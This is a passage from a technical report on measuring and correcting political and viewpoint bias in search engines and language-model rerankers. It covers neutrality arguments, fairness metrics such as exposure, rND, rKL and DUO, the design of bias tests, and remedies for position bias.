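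Grimmelmann (2010), the best-known sceptic of search neutrality, examined eight meanings of the term in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* and rejected them all. In a 2011 summary of the chapter, Grimmelmann argues that treating all websites equally makes no sense because people use search engines to tell websites apart, that relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce, and that a duty to return only objectively "good" results would dictate what users may see.

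These objections rest on the claim that search is subjective. A search engine's results are guesses about what different people want, so a regulator has no correct order to compare them with. On this view, Yahoo's high ranking of Foundem shows only that Yahoo and Google had different opinions. *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* (Goldman, 2011) quotes a passage in which Grimmelmann applies this claim to political balance. He argues that steering users to opposing views "is not properly described as search neutrality", because it assumes that some results are objectively correct.

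This is a good objection to calling equal room neutral, but a weaker one to equal room as a goal, since a company can adopt the goal openly without claiming neutrality. Grimmelmann was writing about what the law should impose on search engines, and a rule too vague to enforce in court can still guide a developer.

Phillips-Brown agrees that search neutrality is impossible but denies that this makes complaints of bias empty. On this account, a system is neutral only if no values outside its aim affect its results. The usual aim of a search engine is relevance, which has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form but discuss an obscure storm, while another is less detailed but covers Hurricane Katrina. To rank them, someone must decide how much weight to give detail and popularity, which the aim of relevance doesn't determine. The searcher's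 purpose sometimes settles this, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose specific enough to do so.

Outside values can affect a ranking in two ways. They can override relevance, as when a search engine buries a report about a scandal to protect a politician its owners support. This is avoidable, and people can reasonably object to it. Foundem made this kind of complaint about Google, and in 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals. Outside values can also complement relevance by settling a comparison that relevance leaves open. Because a ranking can't avoid this, a sensible complaint has to be about which values the company chose.

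The argument assumes that relevance settles some comparisons and leaves others open. Some philosophers dispute this. For arguments on a disputed question, one could say that a ranker's preference overrides quality when the ranker places an argument below another that is worse in every respect. If argument C is clearer, better supported and more relevant than some argument for a ban, but ranks lower because of its stance, the ranker has made a mistake by any reasonable standard of quality. If each argument is better in some respects, the order reflects a choice of values, which the developer should be able to explain.

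### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia handles disputed questions with a rule of due weight, which gives each significant view space in an article in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. Support among the general public doesn't count, and the views of tiny minorities usually get no mention outside articles about those views. In effect, articles match the mix of views in a pool from which editors have removed unreliable sources. This protects Wikipedia against people who flood the pool, but makes the result depend heavily on which sources the editors trust.

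In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and later left, objects to this dependence. He wants articles to take no side in a controversy, even when one side dominates universities and the mainstream press. People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so a list of reliable sources decides many disputes in advance. One of his examples is the theory that the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory. Wikipedia at first banned mention of it or called it a conspiracy theory, depending on the article, although by 2021 scientists were discussing it seriously. The example shows a weakness of expert weighting, which can be slow to respond when expert opinion is changing.

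Sanger's alternative also requires someone to decide which views are too marginal to include. The essay accepts that Wikipedia can't represent every view, because the world has many cranks. People with different worldviews will also disagree about which views to leave out.

Due weight would also be harder to apply in a ranking than in an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia editor can give a minority view one sentence and add that few experts share it, but a ranker can only include a text or leave it out. On a page of ten texts, a view held by 3% of experts gets either no place or at least one, which is more than three times its share.

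### Whether an AI system can be neutral

Fisher and colleagues extend the sceptical argument to AI. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, and that taking no position tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify a developer's intentions or predict all of a system's consequences, so even a neutral system would be hard to recognise. Training data and human feedback also carry biases. But neutrality can be "a matter of degree", as the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote, so they propose eight ways to approximate it.

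Four of them concern a single answer, where the system can refuse, give a related but evasive reply, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label a biased answer as biased. Three concern a whole system, which can treat all users alike, mirror each user's views, or publish its known biases. The last is a market with many systems that lean in different directions.

Some of these work poorly for rankings. A ranker can't avoid taking a position by refusing to rank, because even leaving the texts in the order they arrived gives some more exposure. Mirroring each user is the opposite of treating all users alike, and it gives readers more of what they already believe. Labels help readers judge what they see, but people in the search experiments who noticed a skewed list still moved towards the favoured candidate. A diverse market requires rankers with different preferences, but models from different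 companies often share the same preferences.

If no neutral point exists, an approximation can be "closer to neutral" only relative to a chosen reference point. The 7–3 page matches the pool exactly but is 20 percentage points away from equal room. The argument for approximation is best understood as advice to choose a standard, state it and measure the distance from it.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers shouldn't try to remove the left lean. Companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. According to Hagendorff, the left puts more emphasis on avoiding harm and treating people fairly, while the right also values loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the companies' guidelines leave out. Honesty requires models to accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines,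 a consensus that people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained this way must lean left, and that researchers who call the lean a problem are arguing against safe and honest AI.

The word "must" is the weak point. Much of the evidence consists of average differences between left-leaning and right-leaning people or governments, and averages can't establish a necessary link. If the lean comes from the values that companies put in their guidelines, they could choose other values. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), for example, reports that Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 on a trait about respecting traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. Conservatives also care about harm, and many disputes, such as abortion, are partly about who is harmed.

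The argument from honesty is stronger, but it covers only factual claims. Suppose a pool has 50 arguments from the left and 50 from the right, and the evidence contradicts claims that five of the left's arguments and ten of the right's rest on. A ranker that removes those arguments keeps 45 from the left and 40 from the right, so the left's share rises from 50% to 53%. Honesty can justify this three-point lean, but not a lean on questions of value. If the left made more of the false claims, the same rule would favour the right.

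There is also less reason for a ranker to favor one side than for a chatbot that answers in its own voice. Listing an argument against a tax doesn't assert that the argument is right, so a ranker can honestly include it even if the model would not endorse it. The advantage of left-leaning authors on Twitter/X depended on the instruction, which is evidence that such bias isn't inevitable.

### What companies and governments require

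Anthropic defines political even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It says Claude should stay accurate and present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This resembles the distinction between open and closed questions, and it allows that questions of value, as well as questions of fact, can be closed.

Anthropic tested this with 1,350 pairs of requests, each covering one topic from opposing political perspectives. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, although GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its individual judgements. In the tasks Anthropic lists, such as essays, stories and analyses, the model writes its own text. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and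 still rank one side's articles first.

Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this default off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice, so users of those products can't assume they will get balanced perspectives.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) divides political bias into five types: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate perspectives unequally, and refusing political questions without good reason. Unequal coverage is the closest to bias in a ranking. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but the evaluation excludes web search because search involves separate systems for retrieving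 and selecting sources. The estimate is therefore not evidence about how fairly ChatGPT chooses its sources.

A later post, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI also commits never to use hidden instructions in its own products to deliberately compromise objectivity. The Model Spec, its public description of intended behaviour, covers the model but not the entire product, so a bias that starts in a separate search system could remain even if the model followed the Spec perfectly.

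The Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" when Anthropic published its test in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Executive Order 14319, signed that July, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

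The order covers responses to prompts and has no rule for choosing between other people's texts. An agency could argue that a ranked list is also an output. Even then, the order bans only intentional bias, and most of the preferences researchers have found in rankers seem to be unintended results of training. The order also does not cover private rankings. A broader rule might run into constitutional limits, because the US Supreme Court has treated platforms' decisions about content as protected speech, as Fisher and colleagues note.

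The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates recommender systems, which it defines to include any automated system that a platform uses to decide the order or prominence of information, including search results. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria these systems use and any ways users can change them. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They have to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including those from the design of their recommenders.

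None of these duties specifies how much of a ranking each side of a dispute should get. The option without profiling can stop a ranker from adapting the list to a reader's politics. But if the ranker itself is biased toward one side, everyone who chooses that option will still get the same skewed list.

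## How to measure balance and run a test

A developer who has chosen a standard of fairness must then measure how far a ranked list departs from it. A formula can do this, but the developer needs an experiment to find out which feature of the texts caused the departure.

### Exposure

Exposure is the simplest measure. Researchers usually give position i in a list the weight

w(i) = 1 / log₂(i + 1),

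which is the discount that nDCG uses. The first six weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356, and they add up to 3.305. A side's exposure is the sum of the weights of its positions, divided by this total.

Suppose a page has three arguments from side A of a dispute and three from side B. In the order AAABBB, side A gets (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 3.305 = 64.5% of the exposure. Alternating the sides, as in ABABAB, lowers this to 57.1%. No order of these six texts gives the sides equal exposure. The most even order with A on top, ABBBAA, gives side A 52.7%, because the first position alone gets 30% of the exposure.

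Equal exposure therefore needs several orders, shown over repeated searches. If half the readers see ABBBAA and the other half see BAAABB, each side averages 50%. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) defines exposure as an average over many rankings. But showing AAABBB to half the readers and BBBAAA to the rest also gives each side an average of 50%, even though every reader gets a page that splits exposure 64.5 to 35.5. A tester should therefore report the typical gap within a single list as well as the average.

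Small differences in quality can produce large differences in exposure. In an example from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), an employer sees three male job applicants with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three female applicants with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. Singh and Joachims write that the women get 30% less exposure, which fits the 29-point gap between the men's 64.5% share of total exposure and the women's 35.5%. Measured relative to the men's exposure, the women get 45% less.

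The weights are a convention, and real readers may stop sooner. If they read only the first three texts, side A's share under ABBBAA falls from 52.7% to 46.9%, which slightly favours side B. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions ways to measure attention instead of assuming it, including eye tracking and experiments that swap texts between positions.

### Comparing the top of a list with the whole

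Other measures compare each top segment of a list with the whole list. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed two of the most common ones, to check rankings of people for discrimination. The normalised discounted difference, or rND, is

rND = (1/Z) × Σ |share of top i − share of whole list| / log₂ i,

where both shares belong to the same group and Z is the largest value the sum can reach for that list. A score of 1 means the most lopsided order possible.

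Yang and Stoyanovich add up the terms at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on. A page of arguments needs a check at every position, but at position 1 their formula would divide by log₂ 1, which is zero. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) divides the term at position i by log₂(i + 1) instead, as does the study of the Touché rankings by Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues.

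The other measure, rKL, replaces the difference between the shares with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the group's share of the top i texts and q is its share of the whole list. D is zero when the shares match, and it penalises large departures more heavily relative to small ones. It also extends to more than two groups.

The table gives both measures for the six-text page, with a check at every position and the log₂(i + 1) discount.

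| Order | Side A's exposure | rND | rKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 64.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABABAB | 57.1% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ABBBAA | 52.7% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average of all possible orders | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best order depends on the measure. ABBBAA gives the two sides more equal exposure, but ABABAB scores better on rND and rKL because the sides have equal numbers of texts after every second position.

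The last row matters more in practice. Random orders of six texts average 0.67 on rND, and no order can score below 0.51, because the first text always belongs to one side. In simulations by Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, unbiased orders of 700 texts averaged only about 0.08. A score of about 0.5 would therefore be very good for a short page but very bad for a long list, so testers should always compare a score with the average for random orders of the same texts.

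Neither measure shows which side benefits. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) points out that when the target is half men and half women, a measure based on this divergence gives the same score whichever group is under-represented. A tester therefore needs to report the direction separately, for example by giving each side's exposure.

When the pool is uneven, a ranking can also get a low rKL score while leaving out the minority view altogether. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues used a pool with four arguments in favour for every one against. A top five drawn entirely from the majority side scored 0.15 on rKL, while one drawn entirely from the minority side scored 1. They found this surprising, but it follows from the formula. In random draws from a large pool with the same split, five majority arguments in a row turn up about a third of the time, and five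 minority arguments about once in 3,000.

The cut points should also match what people read. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) computes rKL at positions 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, which would not measure the order of arguments on a page of ten.

### Degrees of support and kinds of reasons

Texts on the same side can differ in how strongly they take it. One text against zoos may be a call to close them all immediately, while another may be a criticism that acknowledges some benefits. In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) therefore label each text from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). They also record which of seven kinds of reason it gives: inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional or ecological. For example, cutting waste is an ecological reason to ban bottled water, and saving households money is an economic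 one.

Three measures use these labels. Polarity bias divides each stance by 3 and averages the results over a top segment, giving a score from −1 to +1 that shows which side the segment favors. Stance bias measures how far the segment is from containing equal numbers of texts in all seven stance categories. A list that alternates between −3 and +3 has little polarity bias but a lot of stance bias, because the moderate views are missing. Logic bias measures whether the texts within each stance category give varied reasons. All three apply the log₂(i + 1) discount. A combined score averages their absolute values and takes its sign from the polarity bias.

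Each of these measures compares a list with a built-in target. rND and rKL use the list's own overall mix, while stance bias uses an equal split between extreme, moderate and neutral texts, whatever the pool contains. The stance bias score is also high near the top of any list, because one or two texts cannot cover seven categories.

Draws and colleagues applied the measures to the top 50 results for 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms on two popular search engines. Six experts labelled the stances and reasons. After they discussed a trial set and revised their labels, their agreement was 0.90 for stance but ranged from 0.36 to 0.86 for the kinds of reason, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the combined score, 24 of the 30 lists leaned towards the supporting side, according to the paper's table (its text implies 26). Neutrally worded queries often produced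 lists as biased as queries that asked for one side.

The average size of the polarity bias was 0.26 for one engine and 0.24 for the other. Cau and Tintarev later used the same collection to build lists of 40 results for their experiment on people with strong opinions. Their slightly skewed lists averaged 0.09 and their heavily skewed ones 0.35. The engines' ordinary results were closer to the heavily skewed lists, though the comparison is rough because the lists differ in length. This doesn't show that the engines' ranking caused the bias, because the web may contain more pages that support these positions.

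### DUO, a measure without human labels

Human labels are expensive, and a search engine handles far too many questions for experts to label all the results. Ziems and colleagues designed DUO, the score behind their experiment on readers, to do without them. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes eight articles on a disputed question, four for each side.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding for each article.
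3. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the eight embeddings differ most. If the articles differ mainly in the side they take, this direction is the axis of the dispute.
4. The program places each search result on the axis. Results from opposite sides should get scores with opposite signs, and neutral results should land near zero.
5. The program calculates the variance of the scores in each top segment, applies the discount and adds up the results. It then rescales the total so that the most mixed order of the same texts gets 0 and the most one-sided order gets 1.

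If side A's texts score +1 and side B's score −1, the variance of the scores in the ranking AAABBB stays at 0 for the first three texts, then rises to 0.75, 0.96 and 1. In the ranking ABABAB, it reaches 1 after two texts. AAABBB therefore gets a DUO score of 1 and ABABAB gets 0, while ABBBAA gets 0.09.

The formulas in the paper contain two apparent errors. The discount appears as log₂ i, which is zero at the first position. The variance uses the average of the whole list, which would give every order of an evenly split list the same score. The paper's illustration uses the average of each segment instead. The scores above follow the illustration and use log₂(i + 1). With log₂ i from the second position onwards, ABBBAA would get 0.07 instead of 0.09. Anyone comparing new scores with the published ones should check which version the released code uses.

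The accuracy of the axis depends on the embeddings. Ziems and colleagues tested 124 embedding models on whether the axis put the machine-written articles on the correct sides. The best model placed 95% of them correctly and the worst 73%. The method doesn't identify which end of the axis belongs to which side, so they counted whichever assignment fitted better. Under that rule, even random placement would score about 64%. These figures come from articles written to be one-sided, and the accuracy on ordinary web pages is unknown.

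The axis can pick up style as well as stance. For example, on the question of enforcing copyright against file sharing, articles from the entertainment industry's side contain more legal language, so a neutral encyclopedia article about the law could seem to take that side. To correct this, Ziems and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write texts that copied each side's vocabulary without taking a position, then removed the direction that separated these texts. The search systems stayed in nearly the same order after the correction.

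### The audit of eight search systems

Ziems and colleagues used DUO to compare BM25, six neural retrievers and Google. The synthetic test had 3,996 questions with eight machine-written articles each. The natural test had 4,662 web pages from Google's top ten results for 452 questions.

| System | nDCG, synthetic | DUO, synthetic | nDCG, natural | DUO, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
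| SPARTA | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SPLADE | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ANCE | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SBERT | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| USE-QA | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ColBERT | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Google | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.63 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that the systems with the most relevant results are not always the least biased, and that Google is the least biased overall. On the synthetic articles, DUO ranked the seven open systems similarly to rND (correlation 0.80) and rKL (0.83).

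However, the audit includes no random order as a baseline. Ziems and colleagues report that the natural pages' scores followed a bell curve around zero. For ten texts with this spread, a random order would average about 0.66 on DUO, and all eight systems scored between 0.63 and 0.67. The natural test therefore gives little evidence that any of them orders pages more one-sidedly than shuffling would, and the differences between systems may be mostly noise.

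The systems scored 0.65 to 0.68 on rND in the synthetic test, which may show a real skew. A random order of four articles per side would average about 0.30 if the researchers normalised rND with the formula in their paper, but about 0.61 if they divided only by the maximum, as Yang and Stoyanovich did. If they used the formula in their paper, the systems grouped each side's articles together far more than chance would. The wording of the questions could explain this grouping, since "Should Karl Marx be considered a revolutionary thinker?" shares more words with articles that answer yes.

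A single axis also misses some kinds of imbalance. The bottled-water debate includes people who want a ban, a tax, a deposit on each bottle or no change. An argument for a deposit might land in the middle of an axis from "ban" to "no ban" and look neutral. Ziems and colleagues suggest adding more axes and calculating a score for each. This would not reveal a side that is missing altogether, because DUO compares a list only with other orders of the same texts. Ten articles in favour of a ban can score close to 0 if the stronger and milder ones are well mixed.

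### Building a test for a ranker

These measures describe a ranked list but don't explain its order. If a language model puts one side on top, the cause could be the arguments' stance, the writing, the source names, the wording of the question or the order of the input. A test can separate these causes by varying each one while holding the others fixed.

The tester should use the same prompt, model version and settings as the product. In Pagan and colleagues' first audit of Twitter/X posts, the instruction made a large difference, so a result from a different prompt may be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

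The questions should cover many subjects. The left should propose the change in about half of them and the right in the other half. Otherwise, a ranker that favours change could appear to favour the left.

A test should also word each question in both directions, to separate a political preference from a preference for "yes", which the MILLSTONE study could not do. Suppose arguments for a ban win 62% of comparisons under "Should bottled water be banned?" and 50% under "Should bottled water stay on sale?" The average is 56%, so the ranker favours the ban by 6 points over an even split. Half the difference between the two rates, also 6 points, is the preference for "yes". A ranker with only that preference for "yes" would give 56% and 44%.

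Next, writers prepare pairs of opposing arguments for each question and write every argument in two styles. "Where tap water is safe, a ban would stop plastic waste at its source" might become "taps fine here, just ban the bottles and theres no waste". Each pair then gives four comparisons: both formal, both informal, and two with mixed styles. The tester can compare stances while holding style equal, and styles while holding stance equal. Adding another feature, such as hedging, doubles the versions of each argument and quadruples the comparisons. The same people or the same model should write both sides, so that a preference for machine-written text is not mistaken for a preference about the ban.

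People must then confirm that the opposing arguments are equally good, and they should come from both sides. *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results* (Draws, 2023) warns that crowdworkers' own cognitive biases can reduce the quality of viewpoint labels, and such biases probably also affect judgements of argument quality. Suppose supporters of the ban prefer the argument for it 70% of the time and opponents prefer it 30% of the time. A panel with equal numbers from each side gives 50%, but a panel with three supporters for every opponent gives 60%, and the tester would wrongly reject the pair as unequal.

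It takes about 96 raters to estimate the result for one pair to within 10 points, which is too many for a large test. Checking the average across the whole set takes far fewer raters per pair. With 1,500 pairs and one rater from each side per pair, the average is accurate to about 2 points if the judgements are independent. Individual pairs may still be unequal, but the inequalities should roughly cancel out.

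If the product shows source names to the model, every comparison should run with the names hidden, shown and swapped.

The tester should also run every comparison with the texts in both orders. A model that always picks the first text will then score 50%, so the tester should report how often the choice changed with the order. For longer lists, the program can shuffle the input each time. Repeating identical requests shows how much the answers vary by chance.

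The tester should choose the main measure, the sample size and the analysis before seeing any results. Before their user study, Cau and Tintarev published their plan and calculated that they needed 247 participants. Because they planned eight tests, they also lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0063. Without such a correction, ten independent tests of a perfectly fair ranker have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" bias.

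### How many comparisons a test needs

A fair ranker should choose each side in 50% of equal pairs. To detect a true win rate of p, the number of independent pairs needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The number 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of finding a preference in a fair ranker. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a preference that exists.

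| True win rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

A test with 50 pairs can therefore detect only very strong preferences, so a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness. If the tester uses a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% to account for running ten tests, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,330 pairs.

Pairs about the same question are not independent. A ranker might favour a bottled-water ban because it read many articles about plastic in the sea, and this would affect all ten pairs about the ban in the same way. Those ten results then contain less information than ten results from different questions. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

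1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. With ten pairs per question and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a 55% win rate takes about 1,490 pairs from 149 questions. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 2,900 pairs from 290 questions.

More pairs per question cannot make up for too few questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of pairs provides only as much information as 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent pairs, far short of 783. Results from repeated runs and reversed orders of the same pair are even more closely related, so the tester should average them into one result per pair. The tester can easily avoid overconfidence by calculating one win rate for each question and treating the questions as the sample.

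A full test has 150 questions, with ten pairs of arguments for each. Testing every pair in four combinations of style, two wordings, two orders and three label conditions takes 72,000 requests before any repeats. A program can send these, but writing and rating the arguments takes much more work.

### Reading the result

In this invented example, a company tests its ranker on 1,000 pairs of real arguments about a bottled-water ban and similar proposals. Each pair has one argument for change and one against. For simplicity, suppose each pair comes from a different question and the raters found its two arguments equally good.

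| Argument for change | Argument against change | Pairs | Wins for change | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Formal | Informal | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Informal | Formal | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Informal | Informal | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All pairs | All pairs | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The 58% in the bottom row (95% confidence interval 55% to 61%) reflects a preference for formal style rather than for change. When both arguments have the same style, each side wins half the time. When the styles differ, the formal argument wins 70% of the time, whichever side it is on. The overall figure is above 50% only because the arguments for change were the more formal ones in 500 pairs and the less formal ones in 100.

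If the ranker really preferred change, arguments for change would also win more than half of the pairs with matching styles. The tester should look at the two matching rows separately, because a 60% win rate in one and 40% in the other would average 50%. With more than a few features, a logistic regression can estimate the effect of each one while holding the others constant.

The ranker could still have a preference of three or four points for or against change, because only 400 pairs have matching styles and the confidence interval around their 50% win rate runs from 45% to 55%. People arguing for change also still win 58% of the comparisons overall, so the company has a problem with balance even if stance doesn't affect its rankings. It would need to address the ranker's preference for formal writing, since an instruction to treat both sides equally would target the wrong cause.

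### From pairs to full lists

A small preference in pairwise comparisons can have a larger effect when a ranker picks a few texts from many. Suppose the ranker gives each argument a quality score that follows a bell curve, then adds a bonus to one side that is just large enough for it to win 55% of pairs. If the ranker picks the top 10 of 100 arguments, 50 from each side, the favoured side gets about 58% of the places. If it picks only the top 1%, that share rises to about 62%, because a small bonus decides more of the places near the top.

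The test should therefore finish with full lists of the length the product handles. When ten arguments are chosen at random from a pool of 100, with 50 from each side, the share from one side has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Detecting an over-representation of 5 points therefore takes at least 72 such pools, each on a different question. The tester can report over-representation and exposure for each side, next to the same figures for random orders. Running the product's own search on the same questions will also show whether one side was missing before the list reached the language model.

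## Which corrections work

Once a test shows why a ranker favours some texts, the developer can change the model's input, the model itself, or the order of the list it returns. Most studies of these corrections measured relevance or stability rather than balance between the sides of a dispute, so their results apply only partly to rankings of arguments.

### Hiding source names

The simplest correction is to delete outlet names, author names and nationalities before the texts reach the model. This takes almost no work and doesn't rely on telling the model to disregard names, an instruction that had little effect in the tests by Khan and colleagues. The developer should also remove filenames and web addresses, since a name in a filename was enough to change scores in Popov's experiment. Some bias will probably remain, because a model may still recognise an outlet from the text alone.

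The main drawback of hiding names from the ranker is that the ranker loses evidence about claims that readers can't check, such as B's comparison of bottled water with tap water. A developer could keep some of this evidence by screening out sources whose factual claims often fail checks, having the ranker order the remaining texts without names, and then showing the names to readers. None of the studies tested this arrangement.

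### Shuffling the texts and combining the rankings

Position bias can work against texts early or late in the input. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to put a film in its top five if the film came early in the input. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found that models trained for reranking did worse when the relevant passage came late.

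In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that works with any model. A program shuffles the texts, asks the model to rank them, and repeats this several times. It then finds the order that differs from the results on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose three runs return A, C, B, D; C, A, D, B; and A, B, C, D. The program chooses A, C, B, D, which matches the first run, differs from the second on two pairs and differs from the third on one. Every other order has a total higher than three.

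When GPT-4 ranked lists of 20 passages, combining the rankings from 20 runs raised nDCG from 0.609 to 0.649 on one set of queries and from 0.578 to 0.625 on another. This took 20 times as many requests as a single run, but five runs gave about two-thirds of the improvement on average.

Tang and colleagues prove that the combined order approaches the true one as the number of runs grows, if each run gets some texts in the right order and places the rest at random. But a preference for formal prose or for one side of a dispute shifts the order in the same direction in every run, so combining the runs preserves it.

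Bito and colleagues compared this remedy with two others, using three small models to rank lists of films and books. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's results for lists of 25 films. Agreement is the average correlation between the model's rankings when it is given the same films in different orders, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Method | Model runs per list | Agreement | Effect of input position on reaching the top five |
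|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 0.64 | strong |
| Three shuffled rankings combined | 3 | 0.75 | weaker |
| Pick the best film, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 0.83 | fairly small |
| Statistical correction for position (STELLA) | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.12 | fairly small |

STELLA gave the input positions similar chances on average, but its rankings of the same films had little in common with each other. A developer who checked only those averages would have approved it. Checking relevance wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because STELLA was the most likely of the four methods to put a relevant film in the top five.

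Making a model's rankings more stable doesn't always make them fairer. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, had two models rank films and short videos, then measured how far the exposure of popular and less popular items was from a target based on relevance. Combining the rankings from four shuffled inputs brought exposure closer to the target by 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points for films, but moved it further away by 4.5 and 3.3 points for videos. Combining rankings reduces the influence of input order, which may expose a preference that the original order happened to offset.

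Running the model twice and adding runs only when the two rankings disagree is an unreliable way to save money. Du found that disagreement between two runs was a poor guide to disagreement among four new ones, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four runs included the original two, largely because the same runs then counted in both measures. A test of this shortcut therefore needs fresh runs.

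### Training a model to ignore position

Qiao and colleagues trace position bias to the design of language models and to their training data. The design tends to give extra attention to the first words of an input and less to distant words. Developers often train rerankers on lists that a search engine has already sorted, so the relevant passages are mostly near the top and the model learns to favor that position.

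Their training method, DebiasFirst, addresses both. It shuffles each training list and rotates groups of passages through it, so that every passage appears in many positions. It also gives more weight to movements that the existing model rarely makes. To identify these, the researchers shuffled the passages for 3,000 queries ten times each and counted how often the model moved a passage from each input position to each output position. If the model moves passages from position 1 to the top 15% of the time and from position 20 to the top 2% of the time, training examples of the second movement count 7.5 times as much as examples of the first, other things being equal.

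The researchers compared DebiasFirst with First, the method it builds on, using nDCG (0 to 100) averaged over ten collections. Shuffling the input lowered First's score from 51.6 to 49.8, but DebiasFirst's only from 52.4 to 52.0. The rotation and the weighting seem to be near substitutes, because each alone scored 51.9 on shuffled lists. A single run of DebiasFirst also scored higher than the combined ranking from 20 shuffled runs of First in 37 of 40 comparisons.

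Training DebiasFirst took about seven hours on four specialised processors, which is little computing for a busy product. But the developer needs access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only as a paid service. The method is also somewhat less accurate when the relevant passage is already among the first few, and the researchers tested it only on windows of 20 passages. On the collection closest to a public dispute, a set of claims about climate change, DebiasFirst scored 24.9 and First 26.9, a difference the paper does not mark as significant. As with shuffling, a model whose rankings don't depend on the order of the passages can still favour one side.

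### Reasoning before ranking

Some rerankers write out a chain of reasoning before they judge a text, which might make them fairer or might just help them justify a preference. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) compared three such models with three that don't reason, using Wikipedia articles. They measured fairness by how closely the exposure of groups, defined by features such as gender and geography, matched a target. All fairness scores fell between 0.333 and 0.353 out of 1, while nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, ranged from 0.271 to 1.

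Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the fairness score hardly varied between models. The score covers eight attributes at once, and ten articles probably can't represent all the combinations. Their statistical test treated two scores as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.05, which is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The results for single attributes varied more, but they mix fairness with relevance. On gender, for example, the reasoning model ReasonRank scored 0.926 and RankZephyr 0.901, but this lead roughly disappears after dividing each score by the model's nDCG, a measure of how well it ranks by relevance.

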